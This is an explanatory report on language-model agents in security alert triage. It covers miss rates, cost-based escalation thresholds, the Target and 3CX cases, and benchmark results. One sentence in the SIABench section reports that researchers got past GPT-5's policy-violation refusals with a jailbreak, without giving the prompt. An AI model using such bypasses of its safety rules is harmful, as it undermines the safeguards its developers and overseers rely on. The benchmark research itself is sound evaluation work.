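# Language models in security alert triage and the cost of silent errors

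## How security alerts are triaged and where language models come in

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Much of its work starts with an alert, a message from a detection tool that some recorded activity matches a suspicious pattern. More alerts arrive than people can investigate, and nearly all of them turn out to be harmless, so the team makes a quick first decision on each one, called triage. An analyst either closes the alert as harmless, which ends its review, or escalates it for deeper investigation.

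Security operations centers now use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for part of alert triage. They also use them to rank software flaws for repair and draft incident reports. In triage, the most serious mistake is closing an alert that came from a real attack, because nobody looks at it again and the attacker carries on.

### One alert from start to finish

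Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave twelve analysts at a European SOC six cases from that SOC's own records. In one case, a machine inside the network was port scanning, which means probing other machines for open connections, as an intruder does when looking for a way further in. The scan generated 2,034 log entries over four hours. Those entries went to the SIEM (security information and event management), the system that stores logs and alerts and lets analysts search them. Detection rules, which describe suspicious patterns, matched the entries and produced 15 alerts.

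An alert then waits in a queue for a first-tier analyst, usually a junior one. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes this routine first-hand, from a project that placed researchers as entry-level analysts in a university SOC. The analyst claims the alert and reads the source and destination addresses, the times and the type of event. The analyst then checks the reputation of the outside address or domain in threat intelligence services, which keep records of known attackers' infrastructure, and searches the SIEM for what else the same machine did around that time. The analyst writes the findings into a ticket and either closes it or passes it to the second tier, whose members have wider access to internal systems.

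In the scanning case, the asset database, which is the company's inventory of its machines, showed that the source address belonged to a server that runs Nessus, a program that checks for security weaknesses. The scan was on the server's schedule. All twelve analysts correctly called the alert a false alarm, and eight could explain why.

The analysts did less well on the two cases of real malicious activity, both of which the company's defenses had already blocked. Of the 24 answers on these, 19 were right, four called the activity a false alarm and one was blank. The analysts had about five minutes per case and the sample is tiny, but people clearly mistake malicious activity for false alarms too.

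### Why most alerts are harmless

The rule that caught the Nessus server worked as intended, since it was written to find scanning and the server was scanning. Researchers call this a benign trigger, when a rule fires correctly but the activity has a legitimate explanation that only someone with local knowledge can supply. Benign triggers are common because detection teams tune many rules for wide coverage, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues note in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), and such rules fire repeatedly on ordinary activity. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research that blames unspecific rules for much of analysts' unnecessary work, and argues that filtering alerts afterwards deals with the problem only after the rules have created it.

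*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, gives the most detailed count. It covers 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The team looked for the causes of the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onward. Benign triggers caused at least 49% of these, including security tests by outside firms, websites that the center hosted for partner organizations, and failures in the logging system itself. Failed attacks, mostly automated scanning, caused another 27%, and the team could not explain 24%. Successful attacks caused 1,114 alerts, or about one in 13,000, and 1,101 of those came from a single database server that an attacker took over in November 2021.

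These data are several years old and come from one research network that is unusually open to outside connections. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) still uses them to show how rare real attacks are among alerts.

Alert volume varies widely. The Illinois center averaged 134,000 network alerts a day until August 2020 and 24,000 a day in the later period. Automatic blocking handled 45% of the later alerts, which left almost 14,000 a day for a team of nine. Newer figures come mainly from vendors of security tools. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners by the vendor Prophet Security. The median organization receives roughly 100 alerts a day, but a few very large ones pull the mean close to 1,000. Another vendor, Crogl, commissioned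 a survey of 649 practitioners that found an average of 4,330 a day, according to CIO Dive. Some of this variation is probably due to how respondents count alerts, since one SOC may count raw detections and another may count what remains after filtering.

The same surveys report the share of alerts that nobody investigates. Prophet's average is 28%. Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026), based on research with the analyst firm Omdia, puts it at nearly half. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, gives 55% from a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI, and Crogl's figure works out at 63%. All four companies sell products meant to clear this backlog, so the exact numbers deserve some suspicion, but even the lowest is more than a quarter of alerts.

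Published false-alarm rates vary just as widely. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes an AI triage system, cites industry reports of 40–45% and academic work approaching 99%. At least some of the gap comes from differing definitions. When harmless activity matches a detection rule, an analyst looking for attacks counts the alert as a false alarm, but the rule's author counts it as a correct detection.

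### How a language model does the same job

A language model only produces text, so for triage, developers connect it to tools, such as a program that searches the SIEM or checks a domain's reputation. The model reads the alert and writes a request for a search. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes another request or a verdict with its reasons. A model that works in this loop is called an agent. Older triage software also gathers context, but it follows a fixed procedure, whereas an agent can choose its next search based on the last result.

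Banstola and colleagues built such an agent on gpt-oss, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download. They ran it on the university's own machines because the SOC's data could not leave its network. In one real alert from November 2025, a university address had exchanged traffic with an outside server, and the traffic matched the signature of a known backdoor. The agent worked through it as follows:

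1. It retrieved the matching traffic from Splunk, one of the center's log systems.
2. It looked up the domain and the outside address on VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many security scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the address.
3. It searched a second log system, Microsoft Sentinel, for the internal address behind the connection.
4. It checked the records that show which device held that internal address at the time.
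5. It found the device's registered owner in the user directory.
6. It wrote a report, which concluded that the machine was probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain.

A human analyst would have made much the same lookups in five separate systems. The researchers picked this case as an example of success, so it shows how the method works but is weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

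Some designs divide triage among several agents. In *CORTEX*, one agent identifies the right line of investigation, others query the logs and threat intelligence, and another weighs the evidence and decides. Whatever the design, the agent has to judge what to look for and when it has seen enough. Tsegai and colleagues built their test, ALERT-BENCH, around that judgment. Each agent starts with a single alert and no supporting evidence. It can search related alerts, follow an address or user name through the logs, compare how often events occur, look for unusual patterns and identify a machine. It must then either close the alert or escalate it.

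### How much the model decides alone

At the lowest level of autonomy, the model answers questions. An analyst pastes in an unfamiliar command, asks what it does, and then decides how to handle the alert. At the next level, the model investigates the alert and drafts a verdict for approval, as the university agent does. The university's analysts can reject the draft or send the agent back with further instructions.

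A model can also order the queue, putting the alerts it rates most dangerous at the top. This doesn't close any alerts, but if a team never reaches the bottom third of its queue, an attack ranked there gets no more attention than if its alert had been closed.

The highest degree is automatic closure, in which the system closes alerts the model classifies as harmless without human review. Some vendors are moving toward this. SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026) describes Elastic's goal of "Alert Zero", in which agents and analysts reduce the queue until only confirmed attacks remain. Elastic says people still make the decisions, but how much they review the discarded alerts depends on how each customer sets up the system.

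Surveys often measure autonomy by what an AI tool may do to other systems, such as disconnecting a laptop. In Prophet's survey, 44% of organizations using AI let it recommend actions that a person then carries out, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions itself, and none allow full unsupervised autonomy. But only 57% require a human to review every verdict before an alert is closed, so the other 43% may be letting some alerts close unreviewed. Nobody complains when an alert is wrongly closed, whereas disconnecting a laptop by mistake brings a complaint within minutes.

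### Outcomes and measures

Every triage decision has one of four outcomes. The table uses made-up numbers: 10,000 alerts, of which 100 come from real attacks.

| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real attack | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 900 | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Total | 980 | 9,020 | 10,000 |

The 80 escalated attacks and the 9,000 closed harmless alerts were handled correctly. The 900 escalated harmless alerts waste analysts' time, but an analyst who opens one can see that it is harmless and correct the mistake. The 20 closed attacks are silent errors. A silent error occurs when a real attack is judged harmless and closed, or is left out of a ranking or report, and nothing signals the mistake.

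Four measures follow from the table:

- The base rate is the share of all alerts that come from real attacks: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- The miss rate is the share of attack alerts that are wrongly closed: 20 of 100, or 20%. Statisticians call it the false-negative rate.
- Closure reliability is the share of closed alerts that really are harmless: 9,000 of 9,020, or 99.8%. Its technical name is negative predictive value.
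- Review load is the share of all alerts sent to a human: 980 of 10,000, or 9.8%.

A vendor could truthfully advertise this imaginary system as right in 99.8% of its closures, even though it misses one attack in five. A system that closed every alert would still be right in 99% of its closures, but it would miss every attack and leave analysts nothing to review. For this reason Tsegai and colleagues insist on reading review load together with the miss rate. The cost of the missed attacks has to be calculated separately.

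The base rate also depends on what counts as an attack. At the Illinois center, it was about 0.01% for successful attacks and more than 27% with failed attempts included. Miss rates for the two groups can also be very different, so any published figure should come with its definition of an attack. These measures also exclude attacks that never raise an alert. Yang and colleagues examined eleven successful attacks from 2018 to 2022 and found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of them.

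### Vulnerability rankings and incident reports

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could exploit. Scanning tools usually find more vulnerabilities than a team can fix at once, so the team has to decide which to fix first. The order depends on how much damage each flaw allows, whether attackers already use it, and whether the affected machine is reachable and important. Vulnerability assessment is a standard SOC activity, according to *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), the annual survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization. A language model can read a flaw's description alongside threat reports and propose an order. A silent error here occurs when the model ranks a dangerous flaw too low or leaves it out, so the flaw stays open while the team fixes those ranked higher.

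An incident report records what an attacker did, which machines and accounts were involved, and what the team should do next. Analysts assemble it from logs, tickets and notes, which can be slow. At the Illinois center, investigation after a successful attack took 53 days on average. Language models are well suited to drafting these reports, and the university agent already produces a verdict, supporting evidence and recommended actions in a fixed format. An omission in a draft is harder for a reviewer to spot than a false statement, which the reviewer can at least check. If the draft leaves out one of the machines the attacker reached, the team may clean up the others and believe the incident is over.

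### How widely SOCs use these tools

In the SANS survey of June 2026, 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43% used them outside one, often as individual analysts with no shared rules for checking the output. The question covered all machine learning, so the share using language models may be lower.

Vendor surveys give similar numbers for organized use. Prophet found that 40% of organizations were running AI in their SOC in August 2026 and another 56% were testing or evaluating it. In Dropzone AI's survey, which Kelly reported in November, 39% had AI in full production and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. Crogl's survey asked more broadly about adopting "some form of AI" and found a rate of 62%, though only 44% of respondents considered the technology effective on its own. Together, the surveys suggest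 that most SOCs use AI in some way in late 2026 and that roughly two in five have made it part of regular operations.

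## What a missed attack costs when attacks are rare

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts and ten of them come from real attacks, a base rate of 0.1%. A language model triages them all. It escalates six of the attacks and 100 harmless alerts, and it closes the other four attacks.

| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real attack | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
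| Total | 106 | 9,894 | 10,000 |

The model handled 9,896 of the 10,000 alerts correctly, so its accuracy is 98.96%. Of the 9,894 alerts it closed, 9,890 were harmless, so its closure reliability is 99.96%. But it closed 4 of the 10 real attacks, which is a miss rate of 40%. A program that closed every alert unread would have an accuracy of 99.9%, almost a percentage point higher than the model's.

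### Why accuracy figures hide misses

At this base rate, misses can lower accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, because nearly all of the score comes from harmless alerts. With the same 100 needless escalations, a model that found all ten attacks would score 99.00% and one that found none would score 98.90%. The share of attacks among closed alerts is roughly the base rate times the miss rate, so misses affect closure reliability even less when attacks are rarer. At the Illinois center, where one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack, a model that missed 40% of those alerts would have a closure reliability of about 99.997%.

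*100 Wrong Verdicts a Day*, a blog post by D3 Security, which sells AI triage, calculates that 99% accuracy on 10,000 alerts a day means 100 wrong verdicts a day. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of those errors are missed attacks. If there are ten attacks a day, the errors could be 100 needless escalations and no misses, or 90 needless escalations and all ten attacks missed.

Research papers can also omit the miss rate. *CORTEX* reports an F1 score of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, but its results table doesn't include a miss rate. F1 combines the share of those alerts that the system found with the share of its escalations that were right, so a score of 0.78 is compatible with any miss rate from zero to 36%.

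A published miss rate means little if the test contained few attacks. If a model misses four of ten attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 12% to 74%. A test would need about 300 attacks, with none missed, to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

### When escalating is worth the cost

A miss can cost millions of dollars and a needless escalation only some minutes of work, so the decision on each alert should compare expected costs. Four quantities matter:

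- *p* is the probability that the alert comes from an attack.
- *r* is the chance that a reviewer who opens the alert recognizes the attack.
- *M* is the cost of a miss.
- *c* is the cost of a review.

Closing the alert costs *M* if it was an attack and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Escalating costs *c* every time. It also costs *M* when the alert is an attack and the reviewer fails to recognize it, which adds *p* × (1 − *r*) × *M*. Escalating is cheaper when

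*c* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *M* < *p* × *M*,

which simplifies to

*p* × *r* × *M* > *c*.

The threshold is the probability at which the two sides are equal, *c* / (*r* × *M*).

Say that a review takes 20 minutes and costs $25, and that reviewers recognize 80% of the attacks they open. That is close to the 19 right answers out of 24 that Moosmann and colleagues recorded on real malicious activity. The threshold then depends on the cost of a miss:

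| Cost of a miss | Escalate if the chance of attack is above |
|---:|---:|
| $1,000 | 1 in 32 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 320 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 32,000 |

If a missed attack costs $100,000, an alert that nobody has read is already above the threshold, because it has a one in 1,000 chance of being an attack. A SOC would need evidence that cuts this chance by more than two-thirds before it could close the alert. Even if a model is justifiably 99% confident that an alert is harmless, there is still a 1% chance of attack, which is 32 times the threshold.

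The pile of alerts the model closed also fails the test. It holds four attacks in 9,894 alerts, or about one in 2,500. Reviewing the whole pile would cost $247,350 and would catch an average of 3.2 attacks, saving $320,000.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses a simpler version of the rule. Its threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a miss. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the rule on a public set of network records, using two older kinds of classifier rather than language models, and simulated the analysts' decisions. With one of the classifiers, a random forest, the usual 50% threshold missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms, while their rule missed 77 attacks and raised 18,007 false alarms.

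A real SOC should not expect a trade this good, because attacks are common in this dataset and lowering the threshold brings in many of them along with the false alarms. Chowdhury and Tanvir also recalibrated the classifiers' probabilities, adjusting them so that, for example, one in ten of the alerts rated at 10% is an attack. They did this at the same time as they lowered the threshold, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Calibration matters even more at a threshold of one in 3,200, since checking probabilities that small takes many thousands of alerts with known answers.

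### What breaches cost and how long they last

The most quoted estimates of breach costs come from an annual IBM study. The global average in this year's edition is $4.99 million, according to IBM's press release *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), up from $4.44 million in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average and shorter ones $4.32 million, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

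These numbers are a poor guide to the cost of one missed alert. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) describes the sample as 602 organizations that had a security incident between March 2025 and February 2026, so it leaves out organizations where a missed attack did no harm. The American average, $11.5 million, is more than double the global one, so the typical cost for a given company could be far from either. The $1.33 million gap between long and short breaches also doesn't measure the saving from earlier discovery, because large, complicated breaches probably take longer to find and cost more anyway.

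The $100,000 in the example would be about right if one missed attack in 50 became an average breach, but that share is a guess. If it were one in 5,000, a miss would cost about $1,000 and the threshold would rise from 0.03% to 3%.

Estimates of how long intruders go unnoticed differ even more. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident response firm Mandiant, gives a median of 14 days for intrusions the firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 a year earlier. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives IBM's average as 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it.

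Part of the gap is statistical, since a few very long intrusions raise an average but hardly affect a median. The cases also differ, because Mandiant's include attacks by criminals who want immediate disruption, which victims notice quickly. Neither figure can include intruders nobody has found yet.

The figures also cover more than triage errors. In a second post, Mandiant (2026) links the longer median to intruders who hide in edge devices, which connect a network to the outside. These devices often lack standard monitoring, so many such intrusions may never have raised an alert to triage.

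### Analyst time is limited

Reviewing all 9,894 closed alerts would take 3,298 hours. If the 10,000 alerts arrived in one day, the SOC would need 412 more analysts on eight-hour shifts. The cost rule doesn't account for this because it sets the cost of every review at $25, however many the team has already done.

Suppose the SOC's five analysts can together review 120 alerts a day. They can open all 106 alerts that the model escalates, including the six attacks, and will recognize 4.8 of those attacks on average. Now suppose the SOC makes the model more cautious, and it escalates all ten attacks along with 1,000 harmless alerts. The model's miss rate falls to zero, but the analysts can open only 120 of the 1,010 alerts. If they choose at random, they will find about one attack instead of 4.8.

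Sorting the queue well would recover some of this loss. Fatigue would increase it, because people who open one harmless alert after another pay less attention to each, which lowers *r*.

When analysts have more alerts than they can review in a working day, spending 20 minutes on one means giving up whatever they could have found in another. The sensible approach is to rank alerts by *p* × *r* × *M* per minute of review and work down the list until time runs out. The cutoff then depends on staffing, so an alert below it may still be worth reviewing, and the SOC's records are wrong if they list that alert as harmless.

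### Why silent errors stay hidden

After a day's triage, analysts at the SOC in the example have investigated the 106 escalated alerts, so each has a label, the correct answer that people or software can learn from. If the analysts recognized every attack they opened, the records show six attacks and 100 false alarms. The records would be the same whether the closed alerts included no attacks, four or 40, so the SOC can calculate how often the model escalates needlessly but not its miss rate.

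Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision made about a case determines whether anyone learns the correct answer. A bank faces the same problem with loans because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

When analysts in a SOC complain about needless escalations, engineers adjust the model to escalate less, so it closes more alerts. The queue gets shorter and a larger share of escalations turn out to be real. Every number on the dashboard improves, but the dashboard doesn't show whether the model is missing more attacks.

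Training a model on past triage decisions can make the harm from a missed attack worse. If the security operations center treats closed alerts as examples of harmless activity, the model can learn from a missed attack to close similar alerts. Testing a model against analysts' old verdicts has a similar flaw, because it counts a model as correct when it repeats an analyst's mistake.

The written reason for a closure may not reveal the error either. D3 Security describes an agent that searches several log systems, one of which fails to respond. Unless the surrounding software reports the failure, the model receives an empty result, just as it would if the search had found nothing. It then confidently explains why the alert is harmless. The post gives no data on how often this happens, but any agent that relies on outside tools could fail this way.

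A SOC can estimate the miss rate from its own alerts only by investigating some that it would have closed, for instance a random sample. Otherwise it learns of a miss only if the attack triggers another alert or someone outside notices the damage.

### Target, 2013

Security teams missed warnings before language models existed. In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers and up to 70 million other customer records from the American retailer Target. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, reconstructs the attack.

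The thieves entered Target's network on November 12 with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, then put malware on the store registers to copy card data. Around November 28, Target's antivirus software flagged malicious behavior on a server. On November 30, the thieves installed a program there to send the stolen data out, and a detection system made by FireEye raised an urgent alert. More alerts followed when they updated the program on the night of December 2. Target had not allowed the FireEye system to delete malware automatically, so the security team had to stop the program.

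The attackers began moving data out of Target's network on December 2, two days after the first FireEye alert. Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on December 12.

The Senate staff relied on press reports, especially a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, but Target confirmed the central point. Its finance chief testified in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (Mulligan, 2014) that some of the intruders' activity had reached the SOC and that its staff had evaluated it. A company statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act* adds that the team decided the activity "did not warrant immediate follow up." Neither statement names the FireEye alerts, but both probably refer to them. So people reviewed at least some of the warnings and made the wrong decision.

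It is less clear why the team dismissed the FireEye alert. The Senate staff note that it had a generic name, "malware.binary", and suggest that the team may have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised many. Mulligan testified that Target logged more than a billion activities a day, which software narrowed to a few hundred events for the SOC. Analysts opened dozens of cases from these each day. It is hard to judge how careless the decision was without knowing how many similar alerts the team had rightly dismissed.

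Target later reported $248 million in breach costs, according to beSpacific, a research blog. With a loss that large, the cost rule would justify spending $25 to review an alert that had a one in eight million chance of being the attack.

### 3CX, 2023

3CX makes phone software and claims 600,000 customers. In March 2023, it sent out versions of its desktop app that contained malicious code. Investigators at Mandiant told Krebs on Security (2023) that the attackers had got in the year before, when an employee installed another company's trading software that had been tampered with.

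SentinelOne (2023), whose security software runs on customers' computers, saw a jump in detections of the 3CX app from March 22. The software blocked and quarantined the app, and some customers asked about this on 3CX's user forum. According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, the forum's moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and told customers to raise it with that company.

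A week later, on March 29, another security company, CrowdStrike, publicly reported the attack. 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, said the company had received a report of the problem that evening, according to ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack*. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier posts on 3CX's own forum, unless nobody passed them on.

The moderators' guess was wrong but plausible. The app came from its real maker, and Huntress, a security company, found that the malicious files carried 3CX's digital signature. Alerts about well-known software are also sometimes false. Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Technology Institute, points out that Microsoft's antivirus software wrongly flagged many links to the video-call service Zoom as malicious that same week. A language model checking the 3CX alert would have found a known supplier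 and a valid signature, both of which usually suggest that a program is safe.

Most 3CX customers probably came to little harm. Axios' *North Korea-linked 3CX supply chain attack was actually two attacks* (2023) cites Kaspersky researchers as saying that the attackers pursued only a handful of cryptocurrency firms. A typical SOC that dismissed the alert would have seen nothing go wrong, and without the public reports a week later, its records would still list the alert as a false alarm.

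## Benchmark tests of models that close or escalate alerts

A benchmark gives every model the same alerts and compares their verdicts with known answers. Most of the benchmarks below use staged attacks, so the testers know which closed alerts were attacks, which a working SOC rarely knows. Miss rates range from zero to 100%, but the tasks differ greatly.

### ALERT-BENCH

The most detailed test is ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026. They took four days of logs from a test network that underwent a staged attack, replayed them through Wazuh, a free SIEM, and sampled 1,247 alerts. Of these, 225 (18%) came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless.

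Most of the attack alerts came from the early stages of the intrusion. Guessing the addresses of hidden web pages triggered 126 alerts, and scanning for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites, triggered 94. Three more came from scans for other services, and two from privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains administrator rights.

GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, investigated every alert under five approaches, each time starting from the alert alone.

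| Approach | Method | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) | Review load |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 10.8% |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, then self-criticism and a revised verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 14.0% |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen in light of the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 9.9% |
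| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 8.5% |
| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then questions that check the verdict | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 10.9% |

The paper prints only some of these counts, but the others follow from its F1 scores and totals.

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, missed the fewest attacks. It also used the fewest tokens (word fragments), about 5,000 per alert compared with about 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification. In the two approaches where the model reviewed its own verdict, the reviews introduced more errors than they corrected.

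Direct-Prompt's closure reliability was 91.8%, which sounds poor only because attacks are so common in this sample.

At least one of the five approaches escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, and none escalated the other 26. But all five agreed on escalating only 32, so for most attack alerts the verdict depended on how the researchers had organized the investigation.

### What the model did when a search found nothing

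In the investigation records, GPT-4.1 wrongly closed attack alerts much more often when its searches found nothing. Under ReAct, it closed 98.6% of attack alerts (69 of 70) when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% (47 of 155) when at least one did. The gap was similar under Self-Refine (96.2% and 37.6%) and a little smaller under Direct-Prompt (80.0% and 27.6%).

A search can come back empty because the model searched the wrong time window or machine, or because the attacker's action left no other trace. In each case, the model tended to treat the empty result as a sign that nothing had happened. The searches themselves worked, since the researchers recorded failed searches separately.

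Across the five approaches, GPT-4.1 closed 1,148 alerts without retrieving any records, so its only evidence was the alerts themselves. Of these alerts, 937 were harmless and 211 (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an empty search did not make an attack any less likely.

This mistake accounts for at most about a third of the 602 misses. In the other 391, the model had found at least one record and still closed the alert.

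The link may not be entirely causal either, because an attack that leaves few traces is harder to recognize however the model searches. But one comparison suggests that the empty searches themselves matter. On the 120 attack alerts for which both Direct-Prompt and ReAct retrieved records, they escalated nearly the same number, 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often ended up with no records.

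A model should search more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one, because nobody reviews closed alerts. GPT-4.1 didn't do this consistently. Depending on the approach, it made 0.86 to 1.25 times as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. Under ReAct, an average of 0.92 searches returned results before a closure, compared with 1.24 before an escalation. Some gap is natural because finding suspicious records is a reason to escalate, but the low average before closures means that many were based on very little evidence.

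### Two rules account for nearly all the attacks

ALERT-BENCH has a serious weakness. In the paper's breakdown of alerts by detection rule, two rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. One matches requests that a web server rejects with a "400" error, and it produced 187 of the attack alerts. The other matches repeated errors of this kind from one source, and it produced 33.

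A short script could therefore escalate every alert from those two rules and close everything else. It would miss five attack alerts, or 2.2%, and escalate no harmless ones. That beats all five approaches as well as AIDA, the researchers' own system, which uses separate agents to check each verdict and missed 3.1%.

The script would be useless in most real SOCs because someone could write it only after seeing the answers, and because ordinary visitors and faulty software also cause 400 errors on a public website. It would get a nearly perfect score but miss five alerts. Judging by the counts, these are the three from service scans and both cases of privilege escalation, so the script would not flag the intruder becoming an administrator.

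The shortcut weakens the headline result, because the 40.4% miss rate mostly measures how GPT-4.1 handles two kinds of web scan. The rate could be much higher or lower for stolen passwords or malware. The 220 alerts also resemble one another, so a small change in how the model interprets a 400 error could reverse dozens of verdicts. The paper's confidence intervals are too narrow because they assume the alerts are independent.

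Counting alerts also exaggerates the harm. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 page-guessing alerts and 47 of the 94 WordPress ones, so an analyst would have learned of both scans. A SOC that faces as much automated scanning as the Illinois center does might close such alerts on purpose.

The finding about empty searches is better supported, because it comes from comparing the same model on the same kind of alert with and without records. The model's mistake is also harder to excuse when the attacks are this easy. It had a tool that counts alerts by rule and machine, and one well-chosen query could have revealed a burst of errors. But the evidence comes almost entirely from web scans, and the benchmark has too few other attacks to show whether the model makes the same mistake with them.

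### Instructions and fixed procedures

GPT-4.1 does much better with different instructions. Tsegai and colleagues also tested a version of AIDA without its checking agents, in which a single agent searches and decides. Its instructions include warnings that an empty search is not evidence that an alert is harmless and that wrongly closing an alert is far worse than wrongly escalating one. On 300 of the alerts, including 54 attacks, this agent missed four attacks (7.4%) and escalated five harmless alerts.

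Part of that improvement may be specific to the benchmark. The instructions also say that the alert's own text, such as the requested web address, may be the only evidence of scanning. That is good advice, and it applies to nearly every attack in the sample. The team had refined its instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days.

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), of the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, tested a fixed procedure. They invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with half an hour of web server logs, taken either during an attack or at a quiet time. In the plain version, a model saw a summary of the network alerts and gave a verdict. In the full version, it chose from a menu of database queries, wrote its own keyword search, and summarized the results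 before giving a verdict.

With the summary alone, none of the four models ever called the attack malicious. With the procedure, they did so in 81% to 100% of runs, or 93% on average. This looks like a leap from total failure to near success, but the models could also answer "uncertain", which sends the alert to an analyst. The number of closures is more informative:

| Model | Attack closed, summary only | Attack closed, full procedure | Harmless case closed, full procedure |
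|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 | 0 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 4 | 52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 35 | 3 | 85 |

Each figure is out of 100 runs. Even without the procedure, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5-mini almost never closed the attack, because they nearly always answered "uncertain". Gemma, without the procedure, closed every alert, harmless or not, and often gave no reason. The procedure cut the average miss rate from 34% to under 2%, mostly because Gemma missed far fewer attacks.

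GPT-5-mini appeared to handle the attack perfectly, but with the full procedure it also labeled the harmless case uncertain every time. If these results held, a SOC using it this way would miss no attacks but would save no work on harmless alerts.

The 100 runs all repeat one attack, so they show how consistent each model is but give little evidence about other attacks. The attack was also conspicuous, with 286 failed logins for a single user, and the instructions listed repeated login failures as something to look for. The models were small and cheap, and the oldest is from March 2024.

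### When the evidence comes with the alert

Models appear to do far better when they don't have to find the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, a benchmark whose triage part has 135 alerts from two public collections of network traffic. With each alert, the model receives a recording of about 10,000 network packets and tools for reading it. It only has to classify the alert as a true or false positive.

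| Model | Attacks missed (of 55) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 80) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 |

*SIR-Bench* (2026), another test of AI investigators, reports that experienced second-tier analysts detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. On SIABench, GPT-5 detected 95% of attacks and rejected 100% of false alarms, but the two sets of figures come from different alerts.

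With only 55 attacks, GPT-5's true miss rate could be from about 1% to 15%. The task is also easier than real triage. For many of the harmless alerts, the recording contains no attack traffic, so a model can get the right answer by checking whether anything in the file looks hostile. The attacks include password guessing, botnets and floods of traffic meant to knock a server offline, all of which tend to leave obvious patterns.

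The same models did poorly on longer tasks. In the other part of SIABench, they investigated 25 security incidents and answered questions about each. GPT-5 answered every question correctly in five incidents, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in eight. GPT-5 also triggered policy-violation errors, which Jajodia and colleagues overcame with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety rules. A SOC would need a way to handle alerts that a model refuses to judge.

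Other models make the opposite mistake when they receive the evidence, and flag most harmless activity as suspicious. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on activity logs from Windows and Linux machines. The models judged whether each 400-line chunk of the processed logs showed an attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 134 of 166 harmless chunks (81%), while GPT-5 flagged 15 (9%). Judging by the models' explanations, unusual file names and bursts of activity often triggered these false alarms.

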